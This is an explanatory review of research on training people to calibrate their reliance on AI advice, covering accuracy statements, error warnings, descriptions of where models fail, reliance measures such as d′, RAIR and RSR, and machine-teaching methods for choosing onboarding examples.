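# Training People to Calibrate Their Trust in AI: Onboarding, Feedback and Practice

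## What does it mean to train someone to trust an AI correctly?

In many decisions, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it. A dermatologist reads a classifier's assessment of a skin lesion before ordering a biopsy, an endoscopist sees a label beside a polyp, and a newspaper reader sees a chatbot's fact-check beside a headline. The person makes the final decision because law and custom usually hold a human responsible for the outcome. This works well only if the person can tell good advice from bad, and experiments repeatedly find that people do this poorly. Training for calibrated trust tries to teach this skill by showing users where a system succeeds and where it fails, so that they follow its advice when it is likely to be right.

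This research grew out of older work on how people take advice from one another. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, trace it to the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides how to use it. Studies with an AI as the advisor multiplied from about 2020.

A gardener who uses an app to identify plants can illustrate the main terms. *Reliance* is whether she accepts the app's answer or decides without it. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong answer, as when she pulls up a young foxglove that the app labelled as dock. *Under-reliance* is rejecting a right answer, as when she ignores a correct warning that giant hogweed burns the skin. An *error region* is a describable group of cases on which the AI is wrong unusually often, such as seedlings that have not yet grown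 their true leaves. Her *mental model* is her set of beliefs about when the app is right and when it is wrong. She may believe, correctly, that it does well on flowers and badly on seedlings, or she may believe the reverse. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how likely the app is to be right about the plant at hand, so she accepts its answer for a rose in bloom but checks a field guide for a two-centimetre seedling. *Team accuracy* is the share of final answers that are right. If she names fifty plants with the app's help and gets forty-five right, it is 90%.

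Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. People also rely on a system to save time or effort. For the same reason, Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, warns against inferring calibration from use alone, because someone who accepts all of a system's output may be well calibrated if the system is excellent and badly calibrated if it is not. Experiments on training therefore compare people's decisions with known correct answers and use trust questionnaires as supporting evidence.

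Teaching gives a user knowledge she can apply to later cases, while an aid gives her information about the case she is deciding. The usual aids are a confidence score ("the model is right 7 times out of 10 on cases like this") and an explanation of which features drove the prediction. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) similarly distinguishes changing how people receive the AI's recommendations from intervening on the people themselves. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) give one reason the distinction matters in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, which is that someone with a good mental model of a system's errors could calibrate her trust without studying a score for every prediction. She would also be less affected by inaccurate scores. Many experiments on aids also involve teaching, because they begin with practice rounds and feedback.

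Training comes in several forms. Onboarding happens before real work starts, often as a tutorial built on a teaching set, a small group of examples that show how the AI behaves. A simpler method is to tell users the system's track record. Outcome feedback gives them the right answer after each decision. Some programmes work on users' views of their own ability, since people who overrate themselves will reject good advice. Researchers often measure this mismatch as expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Other programmes deliberately include wrong advice in practice sessions. Employers, schools and universities also run courses on generative AI. The alternative to all of these is plain experience, which works well in "kind" environments, where feedback is prompt and complete, and badly in "wicked" ones, where it is slow and incomplete.

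### What there is to gain

Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on every kind of case, and an AI is right 95% of the time on four fifths of cases and 50% on the rest. The AI's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%, so if she always follows it, she scores six points higher than she would alone. If she follows it on a random half of cases, she scores 83%, midway between her own accuracy and the AI's. If she follows it only on the cases where it is 95% accurate and trusts herself on the rest, she scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.

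Now suppose she follows the AI on four fifths of cases but picks them at random, and scores 84.8%. She relies on the AI exactly as often as the user who scored 92%, so the gap of about seven points comes entirely from relying on it in the wrong cases.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this intuition into a method. Their baseline is the better of two scores, one from always going with the human and one from always going with the AI (86% here). Their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information (92%, if the error region is all she can know). They split a real user's shortfall from the benchmark into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. To separate the two, they compute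 what an ideal decision-maker would score if she had to accept the AI's advice as often as the real user did.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who gave people AI advice, with and without explanations, on questions from the American law-school admission test. The explanations didn't help, which Bansal and colleagues attributed to over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agreed that participants over-relied on the AI, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues' main estimate overstates the gap between the participants and the ideal decision-maker, because it lets her fit the observed data perfectly, but they report reaching the same conclusion with a coarser, more conservative estimate.

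The arithmetic also shows how a training study can mislead. If team accuracy starts at 83% and the training merely persuades participants to accept everything the AI suggests, accuracy rises by three points even though nobody has learned where the AI fails.

### Better discrimination or mere caution

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and measure only over-reliance. Suppose that before a course, when users disagree with the AI, they accept its advice 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. After the course, the figures are 80% and 50%. Over-reliance has fallen by ten points, which looks like success if reported alone, but users also reject correct advice ten points more often.

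Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two things that could have changed. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice-taking as follows. The hit rate (HR) is the share of right advice that the user accepts, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that she accepts, both counted only over cases where her own first answer differed from the AI's. The function z converts a percentage into a distance along the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Then

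d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

Here d′ measures discrimination, the user's ability to tell right advice from wrong. The response bias c measures her general willingness to accept advice, whatever its quality. It is negative when she tends to accept advice and positive when she tends to reject it.

d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 before the course and 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 afterwards, while c moves from −0.77 to −0.42. The users have become more cautious and, if anything, slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. The size of that decline depends on the bell-curve assumption. Simply subtracting the acceptance rate for bad advice from the rate for good advice gives 30 points both before and after, so neither measure shows an improvement in discrimination.

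Berger and colleagues also give a formula for team accuracy in yes/no decisions. It assumes that people do not change their minds when the AI agrees with them, and that the person's errors and the AI's are independent:

team accuracy = p_H · p_AI + p_H (1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) p_AI · HR

where p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of the person and of the AI alone. With 80% and 86% from the example above, the course takes the team from 88.8% to 88.2%. A course that left acceptance of right advice at 90% and cut acceptance of wrong advice to 40% would raise d′ to 1.53 and the team to 91%.

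Users should lean towards rejecting an AI's advice if they are better than it at the task, and towards accepting it if they are worse. Berger and colleagues' data include an example of each. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so participants only needed to accept its advice more often. When the task was judging the sentiment of book reviews, people scored 88% and the AI 84%. Participants there already had little bias towards accepting or rejecting advice, and they would have had to become much better at telling good advice from bad to match the method the paper recommends, in which a person and an AI judge independently and a second person breaks ties.

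Across the ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions, people adopted right advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time and kept their own right answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. Taken at face value, those averages give a d′ of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and they show a strong tendency for people to keep their own answers. The larger problem here was that people rejected good advice, whereas much public worry is about people believing whatever the machine tells them.

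Decision aids often change how willing people are to follow AI advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no sign that they helped participants distinguish right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of the time) as without them (40.0%). The shift can also occur when accuracy barely differs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports similar accuracy across designs, but designs that recommended an answer led users, including domain experts, to decide on less evidence.

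### When people and machines fail on the same cases

The 92% in the example depends on a generous assumption, that the person stays at 80% accuracy on the fifth of cases where the AI drops to 50%. If those cases are hard for everyone, the person might instead score 87.5% on the easy cases and 50% on the hard ones, which still averages 80%. Knowing exactly where the AI is weak would then not improve the result. Out of 100 cases, the person would get 76 of the 80 easy ones right by following the AI and 10 of the 20 hard ones right by deciding alone. The total is 86%, the same as always following the AI. To do better, the person would have to tell good advice from bad within the hard cases.

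Zhang and colleagues asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker did 20 practice rounds with feedback and then 40 real ones, giving an answer first and then choosing between it and the AI's. Workers who saw the AI's confidence score switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see the score trusted the AI about equally at every confidence level. But showing the score did not significantly improve the joint accuracy of worker and AI.

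One possible explanation, which Zhang and colleagues did not test directly, is that people's errors overlapped with the AI's. Cases on which the AI was unsure were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every confidence level (65% against 75% overall). When a low score led them to doubt the AI, their own judgment was no better. When the score was high, they mostly agreed with the AI already. The researchers tried to give some workers an advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative attribute, from the AI, but this made no significant difference. With nine people in each of eight conditions, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Whether or not overlap explains the result, it is worth measuring how well the intended users do on the cases where an AI fails before designing a course about those cases.

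### Measures of reliance

Most experiments collect a first answer, then show the AI's advice, then collect a final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this order. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a user followed the AI or already agreed with it.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the common formulas. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user moved to the AI's answer. Neither accounts for whether the AI was right. Accuracy does, and it was the most common measure in the review (16 of 22 studies), but it cannot show how the user reached the answer. Over-reliance rates count how often users accept wrong advice, and under-reliance rates count how often they reject right advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, notes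 that such counts are weak when they cover every case, because a correct final answer that matches the AI's may reflect good judgement of the advice or just mean that the user and the AI happened to agree.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that avoid the problem. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which the user switches to the AI's answer when her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which she keeps her first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. RAIR is the same as the hit rate, and RSR is 100% minus the false alarm rate, so d′ can be calculated from them. The table applies these measures to the earlier example, assuming yes/no decisions and independent errors within each group of cases.

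| How the user treats the AI | Team accuracy | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ignores it | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% | undefined |
| Always follows it | 86% | 100% | 100% | 0% | undefined |
| Follows it on a random half | 83% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Follows it on a random four fifths | 84.8% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Follows it only where it is strong | 92% | 65% | 88% | 71% | 1.76 |

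Even the best user in the table accepts 29% of the wrong advice that contradicts her, because she follows the AI in cases where it is right 95% of the time and wrong the other 5%. Under the common definition, every acceptance of wrong advice counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues object that this judges a decision by luck. Under their definition, someone over-relies only when she follows the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. This definition is better founded but harder to use, because it requires estimating what the ideal decision-maker would have known. Most studies still measure over-reliance by outcomes, so even perfect training is unlikely to bring it to zero in their results.

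All of these measures suit tasks with one right answer and a single piece of advice. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that they work poorly for chatbots, because a conversation has no single point at which the user accepts or rejects advice. A reply may also be half right, and a user may keep its structure but discard a claim. They suggest measuring how much of the output remains in the user's final text, whether the user checks sources, and, when experimenters plant errors, how closely what the user accepts matches what is correct.

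## Is it enough to tell users how accurate an AI is?

The simplest form of training is a sentence or two that users read before they start, such as "this system is right 86% of the time" or "this system can make mistakes". In the earlier example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 86% of the time. If those two numbers are all she knows, her best policy is to accept every piece of advice. She would be right 92% of the time if she followed the AI only where it is strong, but she can't work out from one overall figure which cases those are. An accuracy figure can change her response bias, which is most of what she needs if the AI is far better than she is. It can improve her discrimination only indirectly, by prompting her to check the advice more carefully against what she already knows.

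### Stating an accuracy figure

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 online workers to predict the outcomes of forty speed dates. A worker read about one of the daters, guessed whether that person would want a second meeting, saw a model's prediction and could then change the guess. Some workers saw no accuracy figure. Others read that the model was right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large earlier data set, and were reminded of the figure with every prediction. The figures were genuine because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. All four made the same predictions on the forty dates, so every worker saw the same advice.

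The stated accuracy affected how often workers switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it. After twenty dates, each worker saw their own score and the model's, which was 80% for every worker. From then on, the stated accuracy mattered less. A bonus for each correct answer made no significant difference.

A second experiment varied the model's score on the first twenty dates. The model's stated accuracy still affected trust after a perfect score, but had at most a very small effect after a score of 55%. Yin and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggests that people compare the model's score with their own and trust the model more if it did better, unless its score fell far short of its stated accuracy.

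Both measures track how willing people were to accept advice, regardless of whether it was right. Since the advice was identical, a worker who read "95%" had no better basis for deciding which of the forty predictions to accept than one who read "60%". The experiments show that people respond to an accuracy figure and revise their trust when they see the model perform differently, but not that anyone got better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

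Revising trust in this way is sensible when the cases users meet differ from the developer's test data, but twenty cases are a small sample. In about two of every five such samples, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will score 70% or lower, or 90% or higher. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same speed-dating task and found that workers gave the observed score a lot of weight anyway. Whether the model reported high or low confidence in its predictions changed how likely workers thought the predictions were to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed them. Stated and observed accuracy affected both this belief and their behavior. Zhang and colleagues saw workers follow high-confidence predictions more often, but they compared different predictions from one model, while Rechkemmer and Yin compared different models.

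People may also respond to the mere presence of a number. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a set of experiments on detecting deception, participants trusted the machine more when they saw any accuracy figure than when they saw none, even if the figure was 50%, which is no better than guessing on a yes/no question. When the researchers also explained the percentage as a number of correct answers out of a total, the 50% figure had almost no effect. Participants' trust and accuracy both tended to rise and fall with the figure they saw. Because the machine's advice was good, extra trust made participants more accurate even when it was based on a false figure.

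Other experiments on accuracy figures have had mixed results. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), another study of deception, an accuracy statement combined with written guidelines did not significantly raise trust. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) summarises a study by Kim and Song in which people who read either "80% accuracy" or "20% error rate" trusted the AI less, and accepted its suggestions less often, than people who read neither. One likely reason the results differ is that users start with different assumptions about how good an AI is, so the same figure disappoints some and reassures others. That doesn't explain why a figure of 50% would raise trust.

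### Warning users that the AI can be wrong

Many regulators and developers rely on warnings. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can understand the systems' limits and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on AI. The psychologists Vicente and Matute tested whether a short notice is enough.

Their participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the right diagnosis. A simulated AI labelled sixty pictures and got ten wrong, all of the same kind, which in the first experiment had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI. The researchers wanted to know whether people would accept the wrong labels and whether they would keep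 making the AI's mistake on their own.

In the first experiment, 175 students read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, replaced the figure with a general warning that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The third also had a group that read the warning but never saw AI advice. The table gives the error rates on the kind of picture that the AI got wrong. The second experiment's rates are averages over its two versions of the task.

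| Experiment | What participants read | Errors while the AI advised | Errors afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

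Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but their evidence is thin. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, and the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the assisted phase. Kim and Song found no difference between the two wordings either.

The general warning nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third, a preregistered repeat with the same text. In the third experiment, warned participants accepted so much wrong advice that they made errors eight times as often as people working alone. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning protected people once the AI was gone, because the unwarned group's error rate then differed significantly from that of the group that never had an AI, and the warned group's did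 not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment gives this conclusion only weak support.

Participants could also know the AI's approximate error rate and still follow its wrong advice. In the first experiment, the group that read nothing about accuracy accepted the most wrong advice, even though its estimate of the AI's error rate (22%) was closer to the true rate (17%) than those of the two informed groups (27% and 35%). The AI failed on one recognisable kind of picture, and knowing how often it fails does not help people recognise that kind.

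It is unclear whether the warnings that worked made people better at telling the AI's correct labels from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, people accepted fewer wrong labels and made no more errors on the other pictures, which looks like an improvement. However, the task was so easy that people could do it almost perfectly alone, so someone who read the warning and then ignored the AI would have produced the same pattern. In the third experiment, only the pictures with 40% dark cells gave people a reason to want help, since unassisted participants misclassified them 13% of the time. The AI labelled these pictures correctly, and the warned group erred on 5% of them, against 3% for the unwarned group. General caution about the AI would produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is too small to settle the question. A harder task, where ignoring good advice leads to more errors, would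 be a better test.

Other experiments that Vicente and Matute cite suggest that warnings can leave people trusting an AI too much or make them trust it too little. Vered and colleagues explained an AI's limitations and possible sources of error to their participants, who followed its wrong recommendations anyway. Gaba and colleagues found that a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

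### Describing where the AI is weak

A written description of where an AI tends to fail gives users information that an overall accuracy figure lacks. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call these "behavior descriptions". One of their examples is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. They advise developers to keep the descriptions short, limit them to common or serious failures, and word them so that users know whether to override the AI and what to do instead.

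Cabrera and colleagues argue that developers often can't remove a weakness they know about, because training a model to avoid one failure can introduce others and the necessary data may be expensive or hard to find. Users have to work with the flawed model in the meantime. Developers can also revise the notes whenever they update the model, which may stop users from applying old expectations to the new version.

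To test the idea, the researchers gave 225 online workers one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Within each task, a third of the workers had no AI, a third had a simulated AI with a stated accuracy of 90%, and a third had the same AI plus descriptions. Each worker labelled thirty items. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but often erred on two other kinds of item, getting 2 of 5 right for one and 1 of 5 for the other. In the review task, these were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were pairs of similar wrens and similar woodpeckers. Overall, the AI was right 73% of the time, well below the stated 90%. The researchers overstated its accuracy to both groups with an AI because a test with a true 90% would have taken too long.

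The descriptions, such as "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time", appeared beside the ten items they applied to, which makes them partly a decision aid of the kind described earlier. Workers never had to remember the error regions, so the experiment can't show whether they would have remembered them after the descriptions were removed.

Workers with descriptions scored higher than workers without an AI on the review and bird tasks, but not significantly higher than workers who had only the AI. On satellite images, where unaided people were already right about 90% of the time, the three groups did not differ. Workers with descriptions also rated the AI no more or less trustworthy or helpful than workers without them did.

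The woodpecker results are the clearest sign of better discrimination in any of these experiments. Workers who saw only the AI's label did worse on woodpeckers than workers with no AI, because they accepted wrong labels they could have corrected. Workers who also read that the AI confused the two species did as well as unaided workers. They did no worse than the label-only group on ordinary birds, where both groups beat unaided workers, so general caution can't explain the improvement. But the descriptions made no significant difference in the other five error regions across the three tasks.

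The review task shows why knowing that the AI is weak may not help. Reviews are either real or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time on some group of them, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A worker who followed the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversed its answer on the ten marked ones would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Always following the AI would have got 73% right, and the workers with descriptions averaged less than that. Cabrera and colleagues think the workers didn't know what to do once they learned that the AI was probably wrong. Unaided workers were right only 56% of the time, so their own judgment was little help. The limited gain came from the ordinary reviews, where workers relied more on the AI, and they may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that it was reliable there.

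A better description for this task might have been "on reviews like this, choose the opposite of the AI's answer". That would have told users what to do instead of only describing the AI's weakness, but it works only when there are two possible answers and the AI is wrong more often than right.

### When the AI and the user have different goals

An accuracy figure is useful only if the AI predicts what the user wants to know and someone can later check the answer. Neither is true in child welfare, where some agencies use a model to help staff decide which reports of maltreatment need attention first. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes an agency whose workers look for immediate danger to the child, while its model predicts indirect signs of risk over a much longer period. A worker who overrides a low score because the caller describes a child in danger tonight may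 be right even if the model's prediction is also right. Telling her the model is 80% accurate would not help her decide whether to override the score.

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that training in such settings should instead aim for critical use, the ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge the AI lacks. The researchers tested this in a randomised online experiment in which novices practised making screening decisions with an AI's help, in a sped-up setting where nothing was at stake. After this practice, the novices disagreed with the AI in patterns resembling those of experienced workers. When explaining their decisions, they drew on the written case narratives, which the model could not access, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

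These explanations suggest that the novices were choosing when to disagree with the AI, not just becoming more suspicious of it. But without agreed right answers, nobody can calculate their hit rate or false alarm rate. They are instead judged by how closely they resemble experienced workers, a standard that is only as good as those workers' own judgment. The novices also learned by practising on cases, which takes longer than reading a statement.

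## Which examples best show a user where an AI fails?

Practice takes time, so a course designer has to choose which cases to show. Random cases are a poor choice when the AI is usually right. If it is right 86% of the time, ten random cases will contain one or two errors on average, and those errors may have nothing in common that a user could notice. A designer who already knows where the AI fails can choose cases that reveal the pattern. Researchers in machine teaching, the branch of computer science that studies this choice, look for the smallest set of examples that will lead a learner with a known learning rule to a given belief.

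### Teaching a learner whose rule is known

Suppose the gardener's app misidentifies every seedling shorter than 4 cm and is right about every taller one. She knows only that the cut-off is somewhere between 0 and 10 cm. If she tries the app on seedlings of random heights and looks up the right answers, she learns that the cut-off lies between the tallest failure and the shortest success. With nine random seedlings, that gap is about 2 cm on average. If she picks the heights herself, she can halve the gap with each test, so four tests narrow it to about 0.6 cm. A teacher who knows the cut-off can narrow it to 0.2 cm by showing her just two seedlings, a failure at 3.9 cm and a success at 4.1 cm. She would need about a hundred random seedlings to do as well.

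Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, starts from an example of this kind and builds a general formulation. The teacher knows the truth, θ*, and chooses the teaching set D that minimises

loss(learner's belief after D, θ*) + effort(D)

The loss measures how far the learner's belief is from the truth. The effort is the work of making the examples, presenting them and taking them in.

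Zhu's learner is Bayesian, so she begins with a prior, a probability for each possible answer, and updates it with every example. Zhu sets the loss to −log p(θ* | D), which falls as the learner puts more probability on the true answer θ* after seeing the examples D. If each example adds a penalty of c, the teacher minimises −log p(θ* | D) + c|D|, where |D| is the number of examples. The gardener begins by treating every cut-off between 0 and 10 cm as equally likely, and the lesson narrows that range to the gap between the two seedlings. If the gap has width ε, the loss is log ε and the total for two examples is log ε + 2c. The teacher can make this as low as she likes by moving the two seedlings closer together, so a third example would only add another c.

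The gardener may not be able to tell 3.9 cm from 4.1 cm by eye. Zhu allows for this by setting the effort to c/ε, so examples become harder to learn from as they get more alike. The total, log ε + c/ε, is then smallest when ε = c, so a learner with poor eyesight, who has a large c, needs examples that are further apart.

Sometimes it is best to show the user no examples. Suppose a user thinks an app is equally likely to be good or bad at seedlings, and each example multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by about 2.7. If each example carries a penalty of 0.05, on the same scale as the loss, the best number of examples under Zhu's formula is three. If the penalty is 0.5, the best number is zero, and the user keeps her prior.

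Zhu's teacher can invent any example, but someone designing an onboarding tutorial usually has to pick from real cases with known answers. Ma, Nowak and colleagues (2018), in *Teacher Improves Learning by Selecting a Training Subset*, prove that a few cases picked from a random pool can teach better than the whole pool. One of their learners puts the cut-off midway between the closest failure and success she has seen. Suppose the pool has failures at 1, 2.5 and 3.6 cm and successes at 5.4, 6.6 and 9 cm. If she sees all six, she puts the cut-off at 4.5 cm. If she sees only the pair at 2.5 and 5.4 cm, she puts it at 3.95 cm, which is almost exactly right. As the pool grows, her error shrinks in proportion to 1/n if she sees all n cases, and in proportion to 1/n² if the teacher shows her only the pair most symmetrical about the true cut-off.

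That result depends on the teacher knowing how this learner thinks. The pair at 2.5 and 5.4 cm would leave Zhu's Bayesian gardener with a gap of 2.9 cm, which is worse than the 1.8 cm gap the full pool would leave. Zhu calls it a strong assumption that the teacher knows how the learner learns, and suggests that future teachers could estimate the learner's state by testing her.

The most useful examples can be unusual ones. In *Toward a general, scaleable framework for Bayesian teaching*, Eaves and Shafto (2016) taught topic models, which are programs that sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. In a small artificial case, the best single document for teaching two topics mixed them, although the model itself would mostly generate documents about one topic or the other. Chosen documents had the largest advantage over random ones when there were very few, and the advantage had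 nearly gone with four documents. The learners were computer programs, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to the same selection.

### Teaching a user when to defer

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) apply machine teaching to AI advice in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. They assume that the user is already trained in the task and that her skill stays the same. She has to learn when to defer, meaning when to accept the AI's answer.

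In Mozannar and colleagues' model, the user starts with a prior rule, such as deferring to the AI whenever she thinks her own chance of being wrong is above 20%. Teaching adds a set of examples, and with each one she remembers the right action (defer or decide alone) and a radius, which sets how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. If a new case falls within no example's radius, she uses her prior rule. If it falls within one, she does what that example taught her. If it falls within several that disagree, she takes a weighted vote in which more similar examples count for more. They based the model on cognitive science research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar past experiences.

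For example, one beech seedling might teach the gardener not to trust the app on any plant without true leaves. A rose in bloom is far outside the radius of that lesson, so she judges the app's answer about it as she did before.

To choose the examples, a designer needs cases with known answers that the AI was not trained on, an estimate of how often the user would be wrong on each case, and a measure of how similar the cases are. Deferring to the AI is the right action on a case if the user's expected error is at least as large as the AI's. To measure similarity, Mozannar and colleagues suggest embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent images or texts, because similar cases tend to get similar numbers.

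The selection then works as follows:

1. Calculate how many errors a simulated user would make on all the cases if she followed only her prior rule.
2. For every case and every possible radius, calculate how many errors she would make if she also learned that example.
3. Keep the example and radius that reduce her errors the most.
4. Repeat from step 2 with that lesson in place, until the teaching set has the planned number of examples.

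This is a greedy algorithm, meaning it makes the best choice at each step without planning ahead. It counts only the errors that remain, so there is no benefit in adding an example on something the user has already learned from an earlier one or handled well from the start.

With a larger radius, one example can teach the user about more cases, but the radius also takes in more exceptions. A setting called α controls this trade-off by fixing the minimum share of cases within the radius that have the same right action as the example.

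The user can't see the radius, so the tutorial has to convey it. After she answers the example and gets feedback, she sees two more cases, one just inside the edge of the region and one just outside it, where the opposite action is right. They serve the same purpose as the seedlings at 3.9 and 4.1 cm. She also sees the words most typical of the region, then writes a rule in her own words.

### A guarantee for the greedy choice

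There are more than 10²¹ ways to choose nine examples from a thousand cases, so a designer can't compare them all. Mozannar and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm comes reasonably close to the best choice:

L(D_m) ≤ (1 − 1/e) · L(D*) + (1/e) · L(∅)

L is the user's loss, which can be read as her error rate. L(D_m) is her loss after the m examples the algorithm chose, L(D*) after the best possible examples, and L(∅) with no teaching. Since 1/e is about 0.37, the right-hand side is a weighted average, with a weight of 63% on L(D*) and 37% on L(∅). If the user would make errors on 40% of cases without teaching and on 20% with the best examples, her error rate after the algorithm's examples is guaranteed to be at most 0.63 × 0.20 + 0.37 × 0.40, or about 27%.

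The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an example helps less when the user has already learned others. Suppose the best five examples together would cut the error rate from 40% to 20%. At least one of them, taught alone, must close at least a fifth of that 20-point gap, or four points. The algorithm's first choice is at least as good, so at most 16 points remain. By the same argument, each later choice closes at least a fifth of what is left. After five choices the gap is at most 20 × 0.8⁵, or 6.6 points, which gives an error rate of at most 26.6%. With longer lessons, the remaining share of the gap rises towards 1/e, which is where the 27% comes from.

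The guarantee holds only if α is 1, which means that every case within an example's radius has the same right action. Otherwise two lessons can contradict each other, and adding an example can make the user perform worse. The user must also learn exactly the radius that the tutorial is meant to convey, and the designer must have the right prior, similarity measure and error rates for that user. The guarantee covers only the cases the algorithm chose examples from, so performance on new cases could be worse.

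Setting α to 1 is demanding with a real AI. If the AI is right on 95% of cases in its strong area, the right action on the other 5% is usually for the user to decide alone, because the algorithm judges each case by whether the AI actually got it right. A perfectly consistent radius has to stop before it reaches the nearest of those errors, so the simple lesson "trust it here" breaks up into many small ones.

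### When the designer is wrong about the user

Mozannar and colleagues simulated what happens when some of these assumptions fail. Their simulated person and AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and each had its own error rate for each of 15 groups of passages. The table shows how much less accurate the person was, after 30 teaching examples, than an ideal user who always relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right. These simulations set α to 0, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

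| Condition | Gap to the ideal user (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Designer knows everything about the user | 6.4 |
| Designer doesn't know the user's prior | 6.9 |
| User learns an inexact radius | 9.7 |
| Designer doesn't know the user's error rates | 13.5 |
| All three problems together | 15.1 |
| No teaching | 16.7 |

Lacking the user's prior hardly mattered, but not knowing where she makes mistakes removed most of the benefit. With all three problems together, teaching gained only 1.6 points, less than the uncertainty in the estimate. When the user learned the radius perfectly, though, estimates of her error rates could be off by as much as 25 percentage points without noticeable loss. A designer could probably get estimates that accurate by having a few intended users do the task without the AI.

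In another simulation, which used small photographs of ten kinds of object, the simulated person was perfect on six kinds and guessed on the other four. Four carefully chosen examples raised the person's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, while four chosen only to be representative of the photographs raised it to 94.6%. An ideal user would reach 97.9%. With fourteen examples, both methods reached 96.5%. This matches Eaves and Shafto's finding that careful selection matters most when the lesson is short.

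All of these simulated users learned by the rule that Mozannar and colleagues had assumed. The results show that the selection works if people learn by that rule, but the simulations did not test whether they do.

### Finding and describing regions automatically

With this method, users must work out for themselves what the cases in a region have in common, and only half managed it in a test with real people. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues therefore built IntegrAI, an algorithm that finds regions and writes descriptions of them (*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, 2023).

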